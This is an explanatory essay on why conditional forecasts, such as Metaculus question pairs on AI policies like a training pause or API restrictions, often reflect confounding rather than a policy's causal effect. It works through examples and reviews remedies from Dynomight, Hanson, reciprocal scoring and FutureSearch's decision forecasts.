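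Molly Hickman, who worked on both of the institute's projects and later joined Metaculus, suggests letting people build their own trees. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, which describes Hickman's work with Rajashree Agrawal, treats each conditional forecast as one part of a person's model of the world. Someone might start with a 10% risk, consider the risk if a related event happens and if it doesn't, and find that these forecasts imply 13%. Two people can then compare models and see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or whether it belongs in the model. One person may regard two conditions as nearly the same because both depend on competent institutions, while another considers them separately. Hickman proposes that they forecast on each other's trees.

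Hickman's version of value of information does not require the forecasts to be consistent, because heُ argues that a condition must be informative if thinking about it changes your mind. This seems too generous. If the person who moved from 10% to 13% gave 13% on both branches, the condition would make no difference to the outcome, but the formula would still give it 1.4% of the maximum, which is more than most of the study's questions scored on the superforecasters' forecasts.

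Metaculus added question links in 2025, which let users connect many conditions without forecasting every combination. A user links one question to another that it bears on. Ten conditions need only ten links to the outcome and at most 45 among themselves. But because each link covers only a pair of questions, the links don't show what happens when two conditions come true together.

Metaculus set out to test whether such networks improve forecasts. Hickman (2026), in *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool*, promised a forecasting bot to every participant in the Spring Cup, a general forecasting tournament, who made at least one link. The bots were all built the same way, except that each used its own participant's links. Each bot would forecast daily, and a change in its forecast on one question would feed into its forecasts on questions further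 along the network. Prizes from the $5,000 pool depended on each bot's total peer score against a baseline bot that used no links. By definition, the two would score the same on a question without links.

This is a cleaner test than asking people which conditions they find informative, since it rewards links that make forecasts more accurate. But Hickman expected the scores to be noisy, and with many bots compared with one baseline, some would probably beat it by luck. Metaculus does not appear to have published the results.

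## Does the gap between the branches show what a policy would cause?

The gap usually doesn't show what a policy would cause. It measures how much forecasters would change their minds on learning that the policy had passed, which would also tell them something about why it passed. The conditional probability, P(A|B), is useful to someone who learns that the policy has passed and has to plan for what comes next. Someone deciding whether to enact the policy needs the interventional probability, P(A|do(B)), which is the probability of A if someone brings B about, regardless of what would otherwise have led to B.

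In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight uses vitamin D to explain the difference between a conditional forecast and a causal effect. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. An insurer should therefore be more optimistic about a customer with a high level, even if the vitamin does nothing. A customer deciding whether to take vitamin D needs the results of randomised trials, which suggest at most a small benefit.

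### A policy that looks harmful

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock, such as a sudden jump in what AI can do. Congress passes a safety policy with probability 50% after a shock and 1% otherwise. Without the policy, disaster follows in 60% of the worlds with a shock and 5% of the others, and the policy halves both figures. That makes four kinds of world:

| World | Probability | Risk of disaster |
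|---|---|---|
| Shock, policy | 2.5% | 30% |
| Shock, no policy | 2.5% | 60% |
| No shock, policy | 0.95% | 2.5% |
| No shock, no policy | 94.05% | 5% |

The policy passes in 3.45% of worlds, and about 72% of those have had a shock. Among the worlds without the policy, only 2.6% have. A perfectly accurate conditional pair would therefore show

IF YES: 0.725 × 30% + 0.275 × 2.5% = 22.4%

IF NO: 0.026 × 60% + 0.974 × 5% = 6.4%

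The policy seems to more than triple the risk. But enacting it would not make a shock any more likely, so the interventional probabilities use the shock's original 5% chance in both cases:

With the policy: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2.5% = 3.9%

Without the policy: 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 5% = 7.75%

The shock is a confounder, a common cause of the condition and the outcome. It distorts the gap only while forecasters are unsure about the shock. If they all knew that a shock had happened, the pair's forecasts would be 30% and 60%, and the gap would equal the policy's effect.

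The outcome, or people's anticipation of it, can also cause the condition. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding the treaty, emissions will be higher on average in the worlds where it becomes law.

A condition can also reveal something that was already true. In 2022 a market put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and implied a 5.4% chance without one. Dynomight thought the obvious explanation, clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, was probably right. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and more likely to take other dangerous steps. Their aggressiveness is a common cause too, but outsiders may be unable to observe it until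 the decision reveals it.

### Claude's forecasts about a pause

A 2026 example closely resembles the made-up policy. A writer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, posed as a senior policymaker and asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 about a US legislative pause on frontier AI training before the end of the year. The outcome to forecast was an event, caused mainly by AI, that did more than $1 billion of damage. According to FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude put the chance at 62% with a pause and 8% without one.

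Claude's forecast gave the pause a 1.5% chance. Its stated rationale was that Congress and the president opposed such measures, so a pause within weeks would mean that "something snapped the political system". Such a shock would make both the pause and the damage more likely. The disaster might even be the shock, in which case it would have caused the pause.

These are reasonable conditional forecasts, and an insurer that learned of a pause would be right to worry. But they don't help a legislator decide whether to impose one, because they don't show whether Claude thought a pause would raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.

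FutureSearch uses the example to introduce "decision forecasts", an alternative it sells, so it has a commercial reason to make ordinary conditional forecasts look bad. It also chose the question, and the answer comes from one model. But the made-up policy shows that the problem can arise however accurate the forecaster is.

### The workshop's recommendation

At the 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the forecast probability of self-improving agents was lower with API restrictions (67%) than without them (90%). Aldred's conclusion that the restrictions could have a high impact follows only if they cause most of that 23-point difference.

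API restrictions might cause none of the gap. Suppose the government and the AI labs are unusually cautious in 11% of possible worlds, and self-improvement has a 60% chance in those worlds and a 92% chance in the others. Suppose also that API restrictions pass in half of the cautious worlds and 1.7% of the others, and have no effect. Forecasters who knew all this would match the workshop's forecasts of 67% for self-improvement with restrictions, 90% without them, and 7% for the restrictions themselves.

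This is plausible, since the participants' forecasts imply that API restrictions would usually come with export controls on models. A government willing to do both would probably do other things too.

The bias could also make the gap too small. If restrictions tend to follow a warning shot, as participants expected of AI policies in general, they will be more common in the more dangerous worlds, and their true effect could be larger than 23 points. There is also a direct reason to expect some effect, which is that an agent can't rewrite its own wrapper without calling a model. The recommendation may well be right, but this reason is better evidence for it than the gap is.

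### Is a warning good news?

Aldred later raised a similar problem with the conditional trees study. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI shut many people out of money, voting or free movement by 2030 than if it did not. Aldred accepted that such an event would suggest a more dangerous world, but pointed out that it might also frighten leaders and the public into acting. Aldred asked why the experts were so confident that the first consideration outweighed the second.

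Avital Morris, one of the study's authors, gave three possible explanations. First, only four to six experts had answered each question, and Morris hoped forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold would provide more data. Second, the experts might have thought this kind of event would not provoke a useful response or would be especially hard to recover from. Third, in the institute's separate study of disagreement about AI risk, the concerned participants, many of whom were the same people, had considered warning events that killed many people or did great damage. They expected to be less worried after such events, mostly for Aldred's reason.

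The last point suggests that the sign of the gap depends on the kind of warning, though with so few experts it could also be chance. A gap that combines evidence of danger with the effects of public alarm is suitable for updating on news of a warning, but not for a safety group deciding whether to stage a public demonstration of what AI can do. The demonstration might cause alarm without making AI systems any more dangerous, so it could reduce the risk even if a real warning event would be very bad news.

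### When the forecasts guide the decision

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* argued in 2015 that futarchy, economist Robin Hanson's proposal to govern by conditional markets, could lead a society to the wrong decision. In these markets, people bet on how things will turn out under each option, and those who bet on an option that nobody takes get their money back. Futarchy is roughly a promise to do whatever the forecasts recommend, which one might hope would remove confounding by preventing anything else from influencing the choice.

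Dynomight's counterexample uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher market price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders may find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes. If they learn that it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the bet will pay $1. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price will fall and buyers will get a refund. So a bet on coin B is worth nearly $1 from the start. The probability of heads is close to 100% given that the organiser flips coin B, but only 59% if someone simply flips it.

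Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market, revealing the nature of coin B a day before the market closed. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid coin B far above coin A, although the prices were right by the end.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can solve the problem in general. Two people may agree about everything that happens when a bet stands and disagree only about what would have happened when it is void. They expect the same winnings under any payout rule, so their bets can't reveal the disagreement. Likewise, because Metaculus annuls the branch whose condition isn't met, nobody's score depends on what a pause would do in the worlds where Congress never passes one.

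Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased but thinks the bias can be avoided. In his view, it arises when the decision-maker acts on information that came out after traders set the price. He suggests letting people with inside information trade, announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand, and holding a new market before each possible decision date, with waiting as one of the options. Dynomight asked whether prices would then converge on the interventional probability. Hanson replied that they would converge on the most profitable estimate, and he took no position on which kind of probability decision-makers need.

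Hanson is right about the coins, but the remedy works only under strict conditions. For the made-up safety policy, it works if the shock is public and people forecast just before the vote, but it fails if legislators have had a briefing that forecasters don't know about. Metaculus pairs are also very different from this arrangement, because people forecast months or years before the condition resolves and their early forecasts count towards their scores.

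A forecast can also turn out wrong because it influences a decision, even without confounding. Suppose a forecast of many Covid cases leads to restrictions that prevent them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no restrictions and many cases. Every unconditional forecast is then wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that forecasting the outcome under each possible action can solve this problem. In the example, the forecasts with and without restrictions can both be right, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the restrictions and that nothing else causes both the restrictions and the cases.

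But ordinary scoring can then reward lying. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and an official will choose whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets the first policy chosen and expects a Metaculus baseline score of 0, because a 50% forecast always scores 0. A forecaster who gives the first policy only 20% gets the second one chosen, and expects about +19 for an honest 25% on it. The false 20% forecast is never scored because the first policy isn't tried.

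Boeken and colleagues offer two partial solutions. One is to pay forecasters according to how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy, which works if the options are known to differ by some minimum amount. The other corrects the score for how predictable the outcome was, but the version for yes-or-no questions needs at least two outcomes under each option, which a one-time decision by Congress on a pause can't provide. Their model of decision-making also assumes that the action and the outcome have no common cause, so the result doesn't help with confounding. A dozen Metaculus forecasters are unlikely to sway Congress at present, but their incentives would get worse if their forecasts began to influence it.

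### Changing the condition

Randomising the decision would solve the problem, since a coin flip shares no cause with an AI disaster. Dynomight describes a version that randomises only some decisions. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 19 of the 20 numbers, the bets are void and the decision-maker chooses freely. On the last one, a coin flip decides and the bets count. Each branch then has a 1 in 40 chance of counting, so research that would improve a forecast by 20 points is worth half a point on average, and forecasters again have little incentive to do it, as with any unlikely condition. A legislature would not decide on an AI pause by coin flip, but a grantmaker choosing between two equally good applicants might.

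Hanson has suggested using nearly tied votes, where chance largely decides the result. A pair could be set up to count only if a bill passed or failed by one or two votes. Few AI bills would qualify, and a narrow result can have effects of its own, for example if the losing side refuses to accept it.

Timing is easier to control. If the made-up policy had to pass or fail before any shock could happen, and nobody saw the shock coming, the pair would show the correct 3.9% and 7.75%. If a condition resolves next month and the outcome is measured two years later, the outcome can't have caused the condition, but an earlier common cause could still have affected both. For example, legislators may act this month because they have noticed early signs of trouble that also indicate a higher risk two years later.

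Narrower conditions can separate the worlds that a simple pair mixes together. Four forecasts, with and without the policy and with and without a shock, would give the risks in the earlier table, and the shock's 5% chance would then give the right weights. In general, for a confounder with possible states z,

P(A|do(B)) = sum over z of P(A|B, z) × P(z)

whereas the ordinary conditional forecast uses P(z|B) in place of P(z). The formula works only if z covers every common cause and leaves out anything that the policy affects. If the policy also made shocks less likely, for instance, holding the shock fixed would hide that benefit. Dynomight dislikes the approach for this reason. It also makes weak incentives weaker, because the combination of a policy and no shock has less than a 1% chance of coming true.

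In 2024 Chevalier set out several ideas from Metaculus, including asking about policies with credible commitments, which are further removed from the outcome than later interventions. An example would be a law passed now that requires a pause after a failed safety test. A useful pair would have to ask about passing the law rather than about the pause, because whether the pause happens would still depend on how dangerous the models were. The reasons for passing the law could also confound the comparison, though probably less than a sudden crisis would.

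Forecasters could also put a short-term proxy between the intervention and the outcome. One pair could be about whether a policy reduces dangerous incidents next year, and a second about whether fewer incidents next year mean less risk by 2050. The first pair would resolve quickly, so it would at least give forecasters a track record. But the second also has confounders, since competent developers might both have fewer incidents and pose less long-term risk.

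Chevalier also proposed tournaments in which people look for plausible interventions and proxies whose two branches have very different forecasts. This would work well for finding informative conditions but badly for finding effective policies. Confounding gives the made-up policy a 16-point gap in the wrong direction, four times the size of its real effect, so the policy would do well in such a tournament.

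### Asking for the effect itself

Chevalier's most direct proposal is to ask forecasters what effect an intervention would have. Nobody can score the answers, because the intervention either happens or doesn't, and so nobody can observe both outcomes. Metaculus could still combine the answers and give more weight to forecasters with good records on other questions, assuming their skill carries over.

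Reciprocal scoring is meant to supply the missing incentive. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) ask for one forecast of the outcome as things stand and another that assumes a policy takes effect immediately, with all else equal at first. The assumption is meant to avoid a problem that could arise with mask mandates, where a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate simply because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. Two separate teams of good forecasters answer, and each person earns more for being closer to the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to look carefully for the truth should therefore do the same.

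Karger and colleagues first tested the method on ten questions with known answers, on topics such as Covid cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to be rewarded for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. On the main measure, the matching group did as well as the accuracy group, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the matching group did slightly worse.

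In the second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters estimated how 13 US policies would change the number of Covid deaths. The teams' rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.83. That shows the method gives stable answers, but two teams reading the same research could also make the same mistake. A three-week stay-at-home order ranked as the most effective single policy in the teams' combined forecasts. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though they often examined less strict ones. Seven of the 19 people who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

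AI would be a harder test. The sceptics and the concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement were still far apart after weeks of discussion, so the best answer under reciprocal scoring would depend heavily on who was on the other team. "All else equal" is also harder to imagine for a pause than for a mask mandate. A pause imposed without prior support in Congress might be badly enforced or soon repealed, and forecasters would have to decide whether to include those effects in their estimates.

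FutureSearch makes a similar point about grants, whose effect may or may not include the other donors they attract. Its decision forecasts tell an AI forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to let everyone else react realistically to each option. The method has four requirements:

- a specific person makes the decision
- that person supplies the relevant context
- the decision is soon
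- the decision is hard to undo

The second is close to Hanson's remedy of letting insiders trade. Good applicants are more likely both to get money and to succeed, and a grantmaker who shares the application removes that one obvious confounder. A private reason for the decision would still confound the comparison. FutureSearch says the method seems to work as well as a great human adviser, but it bases this on reading the AI's reasoning, and the track record it cites is for the underlying forecaster.

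A vote in Congress fails most of the requirements. Hundreds of people decide, none of them can supply all the context, and a bill that fails one month may pass the next. Only the third requirement is easy to meet, shortly before a scheduled vote. FutureSearch acknowledges that it did not fix its own AI pause example.
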